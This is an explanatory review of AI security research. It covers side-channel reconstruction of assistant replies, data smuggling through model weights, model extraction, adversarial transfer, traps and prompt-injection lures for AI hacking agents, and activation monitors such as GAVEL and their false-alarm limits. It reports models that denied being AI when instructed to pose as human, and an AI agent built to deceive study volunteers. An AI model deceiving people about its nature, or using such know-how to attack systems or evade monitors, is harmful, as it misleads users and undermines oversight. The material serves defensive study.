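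The software first divides the token lengths into rough sentences. It cuts at each token of length 1, which is nearly always a punctuation mark because even the word "a" counts as two characters with its space. It merges any piece shorter than ten tokens with the next, which also handles exceptions such as the opening "I" above. One copy of T5 translates the first segment and another translates the rest. Each makes several guesses, and the software keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Training took about 12 days on a graphics card.

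### How much the attack recovered

According to the paper's abstract, the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Those figures cover only the first segment of each response, roughly its opening sentence. In the same test, on 10,000 responses, the results for whole responses were much lower.

| Result | First segment | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
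| Topic inferred (similarity above 0.5) | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Close reconstruction (similarity above 0.9) | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The similarity score comes from another neural network, which compares the meaning of the original and the guess on a scale from −1 to 1. Weiss and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold by their own judgement, and it is lenient. A guess about alcohol harming sleep patterns scored 0.66 and counted as a success, though the original sentence was about alcohol harming liver function. In traffic captured from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, a sentence about tourism in the Caribbean was reconstructed as one about San Francisco and scored 0.78. An eavesdropper would often learn what kind of question someone had asked but could get an important detail wrong.

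The table's figures also apply only when the eavesdropper has every token length. On real traffic, the attack inferred the topic of the first segment in 38% of replies from ChatGPT's website at night. In the daytime, when OpenAI's servers more often sent several tokens together, the figure was 36%. For Copilot the figures were 41% and 30%. The researchers had trained the attack on replies from an OpenAI model, and they took the Copilot result as evidence that it transfers between assistants. But Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so this was not a hard test of transfer.

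The attack depends heavily on knowing the assistant's style. When the team trained T5 on ordinary web text, its success rate on first segments fell from 54.5% to about 5%. GPT-4 succeeded 0.07% of the time when given the lengths and asked for a sentence. The comparison with GPT-4 is unfair because the prompt described each number as the length of a word, although the numbers included the spaces. All these results are for assistants from 2023 and early 2024. An attacker would need new examples for an assistant that writes differently, but these are easy to obtain.

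### Who was exposed, and what the fixes leave open

Weiss and colleagues found the side channel in services from nine vendors: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cloudflare, Notion, Writesonic, ClickUp, TextCortex and CKSource. They listed Quora's Poe, Perplexity and CopyAI as possibly vulnerable, and Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot as not vulnerable. They carried out the full attack only on OpenAI and Microsoft services. They contacted every vendor on the list and proposed three remedies.

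One defense against the attack is to pad each message with a random amount of filler, which uses more bandwidth. A second is to send tokens in groups, which makes the text appear less smoothly. OpenAI's developer API already sent tokens in pairs, and the attack inferred the topic of only 18% of first segments there, so even small groups help but don't stop it. A third is to send the whole reply at once, which hides the individual token lengths completely but makes the user wait. Cloudflare chose padding and added it to its AI products in March 2024.

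These remedies hide the lengths of individual tokens, but an eavesdropper may still see when messages arrive and roughly how long the reply is. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that uses the size and timing of encrypted messages to identify a conversation's topic without trying to recover its words. In their tests, padding, grouping and dummy messages each weakened the attack, but none fully prevented it.

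### Smuggling out training data

An organisation with confidential data may let outsiders train a model on it, provided they export only the trained model. Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) showed in *Transpose Attack* that outsiders can use the model to export the data too.

A simple neural network layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. If W has N rows and M columns, the layer turns N numbers into M. The transpose, Wᵀ, swaps the rows and columns, so it turns M numbers into N. An attacker can transpose every layer and run them in reverse order to get a second, backward network that uses the same weights. Training steps alternate between improving the forward network at its official task, such as classifying faces by whether they wear glasses, and improving the backward network at reproducing training images.

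Amit and colleagues gave each image an index that the attacker could use to retrieve it. The index combines the image's class and its position within that class, for instance the fifteenth picture of a certain person. They numbered the positions in Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by only one digit. This keeps the indices close together, which let the network memorise more images. The attacker counts through the indices and collects an image for each.

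The attacker needs control of the training code and, later, a copy of the model with its weights. Querying the finished model is not enough. The attacker could train the model on a platform that rents out access to data, or tamper with the software libraries that a company uses for training. The attacker could also coordinate a federated learning project, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and send every participant the altered code.

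The networks were small even by 2023 standards. A three-layer network memorised all 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, stored at least 5,000 recognisable images. A 20-layer network stored about 21,000 photographs of 800 celebrities. Image quality fell as the number of images rose.

The stolen faces were nearly as useful as the originals for training a new model, which scored 64.3% with the stolen faces and 65.6% with the originals. The stolen CIFAR-10 images were less useful. Amit and colleagues report that accuracy fell by at most 12.5 points, but their table includes a model that scored 34.0% with the stolen images and 66.4% with the real ones.

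Someone inspecting an outgoing model would normally run it only forwards, and the model would perform its official task. Amit and colleagues therefore propose running it backwards and searching for an input that produces something like a training image. If the search succeeds, the model is probably infected.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone without access to a model's weights or training data may still be able to copy it by training a new model on its answers, as Nguyen-Le and colleagues did with the caller test's detector. Researchers call this model extraction, and it usually takes a huge number of queries. In *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) reduced that number by choosing the inputs differently.

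Most earlier methods favour inputs that the target model classifies with confidence. Those reveal little about where one class ends and the next begins, so the copy can put its boundaries in the wrong place. Biton Dor and Mirsky look for inputs about which the target is unsure. They start with random noise and score each input x by

fitness(x) = −max f(x),

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the target returns, one for each class. An answer of 90%, 6% and 4% gives a fitness of −0.90, while 40%, 35% and 25% gives −0.40, which is better. The software keeps the best inputs, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. Over many rounds the inputs gather along the boundaries between classes, and all of them, with the target's answers, become training data for the copy.

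The attack took between 0.6 and 1.4 million queries, 10 to 600 times fewer than the four methods it was compared with, and its copies were 4 to 16% more accurate. The paper won the best paper award at the AISec workshop. The targets were image classifiers with at most ten classes, one of them an AlexNet, a design from 2012, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would copy a large modern model. Over half a million queries, many of them close to random noise, could also attract a vendor's attention.

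The attacker must be able to see the probabilities, because this fitness score cannot be calculated from the winning label alone. Attackers can train rough copies of a model from labels alone, but recovering a network's actual weights that way is much harder. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), earlier work had demonstrated such recovery only with inside access to the trained model or on a specially built one.

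### Adversarial examples that transfer

An attacker can use a copy of a model to prepare adversarial examples against the original. In Biton Dor and Mirsky's tests, 82% of the examples made on their copies also fooled the original, compared with 60% for the best rival method.

Adversarial examples often transfer between models with different designs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that it was easy to cause some mistake in another model, but much harder to cause a particular one. They managed both by preparing examples on several models at once, and they fooled the commercial image-recognition service Clarifai.

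An average success rate is of little use to an attacker who gets only one attempt, such as a fraudster facing a bank's identity check. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022), Mirsky and co-authors at Ben-Gurion and Bar-Ilan universities had proposed that the attacker rank candidate adversarial examples and send only the most promising. *PEAS* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) improved the choice of candidates.

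Adversarial attacks usually add faint noise to a picture. PEAS first makes 200 versions of it with small everyday changes, such as a rotation of up to two degrees, a slight blur or a shift in colour. It adds adversarial noise to each version using one surrogate, then tests the results on a set F of other surrogates. The score is

ET(x) = (1/|F|) Σ [1 − p_f(x)],

where p_f(x) is the probability that surrogate f still gives to the correct class. If three surrogates give it 10%, 20% and 30%, the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. The attacker sends only the version with the highest score.

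Avraham and Mirsky tested PEAS on ten public image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it raised the success rate of a basic transfer attack from 31% to 65% against the weakest target, a ResNet18, and from 11% to 35% against the strongest, a vision transformer. It also improved newer attacks, raising the success rate of one called PGN from 88% to 98%. Each picture took three to five minutes on one graphics card. The everyday changes account for much of the improvement because they alter the shapes and edges that many models rely on, which random noise mostly leaves intact.

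The attacker doesn't need to query the target model but does need good surrogate models. In these tests the surrogates were trained on the same data as the target, which is a considerable advantage. Avraham and Mirsky also argue that a casual observer would not notice the changes, but their experiments measured only whether models were fooled. Some versions were shifted by up to a tenth of the picture's width, which a person who had seen the original might well notice.

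### Misleading an attacker's queries

Other black-box attackers query the target directly. They alter a picture slightly, check how the model's confidence changes, and repeat until the model makes a mistake. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for suspicious sequences in each user's query history. This defence requires the service to keep records, and an attacker can spread queries over many accounts to evade it. *Counter-Samples* (Bokobza and Mirsky, 2024) described a defence that treats each query separately.

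Before answering, the service adds a little random noise to the input x and then changes it to look more typical of the class ŷ that the model already sees in it:

x ← x − α∇L(f(x), ŷ).

L measures how far the model's output is from a confident answer of ŷ, its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the size of the step. The service returns the model's answer for the altered input. An honest user almost always gets the same label as they would have for the original, but the attacker is measuring the model's response to a different picture from the one he sent, so his next change goes in the wrong direction. The defender can take several such steps for each query because he has the model's weights and the attacker does not, though one or two are enough.

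Bokobza and Mirsky tested their defence against ten attacks on image classifiers. Against the seven that track changes in the model's confidence, it made 68% of attempts fail on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet, compared with 30% and 46% for the best earlier defences. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. Against the three attacks that use only the final label, the defence did about as well as adding noise alone.

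Bokobza and Mirsky also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Sending each query ten times and averaging the answers, which defeats simple noise, made little difference. Taking steps ten times larger worked better. On CIFAR-10, it cut the failure rate of two of the attacks from 76% to about 20%. They write that their method still beat the alternatives, but in their table a defence that only adds noise did slightly better against both attacks at that step size.

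Counter-Samples offers little protection against PEAS, which prepares its examples without querying the target model. The defense might hinder boundary sampling, which searches for uncertain answers, because it makes the model's answers more confident. However, Bokobza and Mirsky tested it only against attacks that search for adversarial examples.

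## AI-run scams, defences against AI hackers and the AGI-Safety project, 2024 to 2026

The experts in the lab's threat survey ranked impersonation first, and the caller test dealt with cloned voices. Romance scammers hardly need a voice, because they work mostly by text message. Gilad Gressel, Rahul Pankajakshan and Mirsky called automated scams "a looming threat" in the title of a 2024 discussion paper. They then joined four other researchers to study how far criminals had automated romance scams and how well an AI could run them. The study was a collaboration between the lab, Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, the Indian university where Gressel works, and researchers in Venice and Melbourne.

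### Inside the scam compounds

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) divide the scam into three stages. In the Hook, workers send mass messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the Line, they chat with the victim every day, posing as a wealthy friend or partner. In the Sinker, senior staff take over and press the victim to invest. Crime syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, and many of the workers are victims of human trafficking.

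Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 scam victims. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. For safety, the interviewers took notes instead of recording the interviews.

Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of scam labour is routine conversation that an LLM could take over. The figure comes from one operation in Myanmar, where that share of about 300 staff worked on the Hook and the Line, following scripts and playbooks. The team identified more than 500 suspected sites, so the share could differ elsewhere.

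From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they asked said that workers used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described attempts at automation, such as one worker using an LLM to chat with several victims at once, and nobody reported an AI that ran the whole Line stage alone. The main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

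### A week with an AI partner

To test whether an AI could build trust as well as a person, the team enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from Gressel's university and its contacts, and 22 of them finished. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university recruit with six hours of training and the other was an LLM agent, but the volunteers thought both were human.

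The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries. Each morning, its software assembled a prompt from an invented life story, the day's agenda, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. To make the replies look human, it split them into short bursts, added small typos and waited a few minutes before sending. It went offline at night and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Both partners followed agendas drawn from real scam playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic.

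On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human with 18% (about four). The volunteers also gave the AI a higher average trust score across three standard questionnaires (p = 0.007).

The result for the app is less certain. Ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's, a difference that is significant at the 5% level in a standard paired test only if all four also installed the AI's. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the human partners were novices, without the months of practice a real scammer would have.

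The study shows that an AI from early 2025 could pass as a person for a week among people who had no reason to expect an AI. It cannot show how many victims would hand over money or answer a stranger's first message, because the researchers had told the volunteers to keep chatting. Once the volunteers learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, but some volunteers had wondered during the week whether a partner was an AI. One asked her partner whether he was using AI and believed his denial.

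The university's ethics board approved the deception because the study would not have worked without it. The team screened volunteers for distress, banned links, pictures and calls, set up alerts for worrying keywords and had a person review the chats twice a day. Volunteers learned about the deception at the end and could have their data deleted. Nobody reported harm. The lab had published CT-GAN's code, but the team kept the agent's code and prompts private. Researchers who want the code must apply for it.

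### Why the filters missed the scams

Companies that build on LLMs can use filters to detect harmful messages. The team could not ethically send victims' conversations to outside services, so it had GPT-4.1 write 250 imitation conversations, each covering seven days of the Hook and Line stages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of them, Google's Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's moderation tool 18.8%. In every case, the filter had flagged a harmless message. OpenAI's tool, for example, classed a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Gressel and colleagues therefore count the detection rate as zero.

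Llama Guard did flag 97.6% of imitation tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The other two tools, which look mainly for abusive language, missed those too. The team ran all three tools on one message at a time, and a single friendly message is not evidence of fraud.

The models also failed as a safeguard. The team instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as a human, then asked each model five simple questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No answer disclosed that the model was an AI. The researchers reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. They also suggested that users give a suspicious partner a task that LLMs do badly, the same idea the lab used in its caller test.

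### Traps for AI hackers

The lab had already used LLMs' weaknesses to defend against LLM agents that break into computers. Such an agent scans a machine, notes anything promising and chooses its next command from those notes, so a defender can plant text for it to find. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques based on this, which hide things from the agent, lure it into revealing itself or trap it. Ayzenshteyn and Weiss also led the work on the token-length side channel.

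For example, the defender hides a program's version number by adding invisible backspace characters after it. A person who opens the file still sees "v2.3", but an LLM processes the number as if someone had deleted it, so the agent has no reason to look up that version's known flaws.

One crude lure is an e-mail with a link to a supposed company server, and the link's address contains the words "no_hackers" and "thisIsATrap". A skilled human would probably avoid the link, but LLM agents often follow it, which alerts the defender.

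One trap consists of three files. The first directs the reader to the second for the password, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. GPT-4o identified the loop but kept returning to "double check" the files. In one test it began to invent hidden files after three rounds and hidden passwords after eight.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested single planted messages on three attack tools, each running on four models. The messages worked 55 to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. A message with false information counted as working if the agent merely copied that information into its notes.

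They then planted ten messages on each of 11 practice machines built for hacking contests. The attacker was PentestGPT, a tool running on GPT-4o that proposes commands for a person to carry out. It failed to break into any protected machine in three runs on each, which the abstract describes as a 100% success rate. But PentestGPT also failed to break into four of the machines when they had no protection, so only the other seven provide evidence that the messages worked.

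An attacker could warn the agent about the traps. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, and the traps' success rate fell from 84% to 1%. However, the agent also treated 94% of harmless data as traps, which would make it nearly useless for hacking. The most balanced attacker combined several detectors. It fell for 14% of traps and wrongly avoided 25% of harmless data. Even so, if each trap works independently, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

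1 − (1 − 0.142)^10 ≈ 78%.

### Would the traps stop a newer agent?

The models in these tests date from 2024, but newer ones still choose decoys when asked what to attack. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), describes a study in which the company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models imitation file listings and server logs and asked what looked worth attacking. The models chose the decoys about 78% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers. Often a model identified a decoy in its reasoning and chose it anyway. But the models also found 77% of the real flaws, compared with 44% for humans. Decoys tend to distract humans from the real target, and this effect largely disappeared with the models. Each model saw one prompt and had no tools, so the study tested judgement rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

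In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran working agents, though on small models. One agent ignored every decoy because it had already found a real password-like key leaking from the server. In a larger test, removing the leak cut successful thefts from 20 out of 20 to none. Replacing the leaked key with a fake one could not reduce thefts further, but it exposed the agent in 19 of 20 runs. In a separate trial, a legitimate AI agent also took the fake key, and the system locked it out. Ghifiardi used ordinary decoys rather than the lab's techniques, but it is probably true of both that a trap can reveal an intruder and that defenders still need to repair the flaw to keep one out.

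Other researchers have had better results with more elaborate traps. AgentSnare leads an agent to a decoy computer that an LLM simulates. Its developers reported no real break-ins in three attempts at each of 15 test tasks (*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, 2026).

The tricks that exploit a particular technical weakness will probably become outdated fastest. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads), and that some attack agents now skip machines they suspect are decoys. Only one of the lab's 15 techniques requires prompt injection, and adding it to the others usually made them less effective. False information should stay effective for longer, because any attacker has to act on some things it cannot check.

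Suspicion also hinders attackers. hrbrmstr mentions a study by the company Tracebit in which just warning AI attackers, including Claude Opus 4.7, about decoys sharply reduced their success. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an experiment with 130 human professionals in which those who knew there might be decoys also made less progress. The lab's traps could therefore still slow or expose a current frontier agent, but the 11 machines are weak evidence that they would stop one.

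### Crashing the model on purpose

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also noticed that a few rare tokens in a row could make some open models, which anyone can download and run, produce nonsense. In *Token Mines*, Pasternak, Ashkenazy and colleagues (2026) developed this into a defence for people who suspect they are talking to an AI. The user sends a sequence of tokens that a human would merely find odd, and if the other party is an LLM, its replies break down.

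To find such a sequence, they search for tokens that maximise the entropy of the model's output:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the probability the model gives to token i as the next one. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and highest when all tokens are equally likely, at which point its output is random. The team's sequences reached 89 to 96% on a normalised version of this measure. They tested seven open models from the GPT-2, LLaMA, BLOOM, Qwen and Phi families. Sequences made for one model corrupted others more than 95% of the time, producing endless repetition or a flood of meaningless tokens.

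This could help against a scammer who runs an open model without safeguards. It is much less certain to work on the commercial models that the interviewed insiders were using, because a company can filter strange input before it reaches the model or train the model on rare tokens. The scammer's own software could also discard a garbled reply and request another. Pasternak and colleagues also want to protect people from AI phone calls, but speech recognition would have to transcribe the sequence correctly, and it tends to turn odd sounds into ordinary words.

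### The AGI-Safety grant

In 2025 Mirsky won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council for a project called AGI-Safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Dr. Yisroel Mirsky awarded prestigious ERC grant to safeguard future AI systems*, these grants provide 1.5 million euros over five years.

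The project applies an old principle of computer security, that no single defence is enough. *Pioneering safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence*, published on the EU's research database CORDIS, describes three layers. Proactive safety is what developers already do before a model is in use, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. Active safety would monitor a running system and correct harmful reasoning as it occurs. Reactive safety would contain or shut down a system if everything else failed, for instance with a kill switch. The project also aims to make these mechanisms impossible to bypass.

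The grant partly funded the romance-scam study, which examines the misuse of existing models. GAVEL, published in January 2026, is the first substantial piece of the active layer.

### Rules for a model's internal activity

GAVEL monitors a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Other researchers had already trained detectors on activations, usually using many examples of a broad kind of misuse. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAVEL* that such detectors learn more than the misuse itself. One trained on hate speech, for example, may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures.

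They break misuse down into 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, discussing tax or telling someone to click a link. For each element they collected about 300 short examples written by GPT-4.1. They asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations. They then trained a small neural network to recognise each element from these activations. When the model is in use, the network estimates the probability of each element at every token, and several elements can be present at once.

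A rule combines elements using AND, OR and NOT. The phishing rule is:

create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information).

Suppose a user asks for an e-mail that tells a bank's customers to click a link and confirm their accounts. The detector finds "create content" as the model writes, and "click" when the model reaches the link. GAVEL records every element that appears in the conversation, so the rule is now satisfied and raises an alarm. A request for a poem about the sea would not satisfy the rule, because it involves only "create content". But an honest newsletter that asks readers to click and register would.

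An operator can edit a rule without retraining the detector, and each alarm shows which elements triggered it. After an alarm, GAVEL could stop the model or replace its answer, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection.

### How well GAVEL works

The test covered nine kinds of misuse:

- phishing and SQL injection, an attack on databases
- encouraging delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racism and election propaganda
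- tax, romance and online-shopping scams

GAVEL's average AUC was 0.99, meaning it almost always scored a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one. An ordinary activation detector trained on the same nine categories reached 0.97. GAVEL improved more on false alarms, which fell from an average of 7% to almost none. It added 0.21 milliseconds, less than 1%, to the 31.8 milliseconds the model needed for each token.

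Those false alarm figures come from harmless conversations that the team generated to resemble the misuse. On existing collections of ordinary conversations, the false positive rate was 8.8% for UltraChat (chats with an AI assistant) and 0.8% for DialogSum (everyday dialogues). Broad rules like the phishing one may partly explain the UltraChat rate, since people often ask assistants to write things.

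GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the main test conversations, so real misuse may be harder to recognise. The monitored models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The detector was trained only on English examples but worked nearly as well in Spanish and Mandarin, which suggests that it does not depend on particular words.

A simpler alternative is to have another LLM read the conversation. GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on plain text, but much worse when the researchers buried the harmful content in unrelated chatter. It then caught only 12% of conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL caught 87%. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might be less affected by the chatter. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the cognitive elements.

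One filter in the scam study caught no romance scams, but in the GAVEL comparison its successor, Llama Guard 4, had a balanced accuracy of 94% on them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of scams caught and the share of harmless conversations let through. The conversations were different, and this time the filter received each one whole instead of one message at a time. The earlier failure may therefore have had as much to do with checking messages separately as with the limits of text filters.

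No study that cites GAVEL appears to have repeated its tests, but Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a reason for caution about its AUC. Gao tested other activation monitors on AI agents. One had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases of unsafe behaviour when Gao set its threshold to allow 5% false alarms. A monitor with a high AUC can still score some harmless cases above the harmful ones.

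Gao also points out that false alarms accumulate when a monitor has many chances to raise one during a task. If an agent's task involved ten conversations, each with an independent 8.8% chance of a false alarm (GAVEL's rate), the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.912^10, or about 60%.
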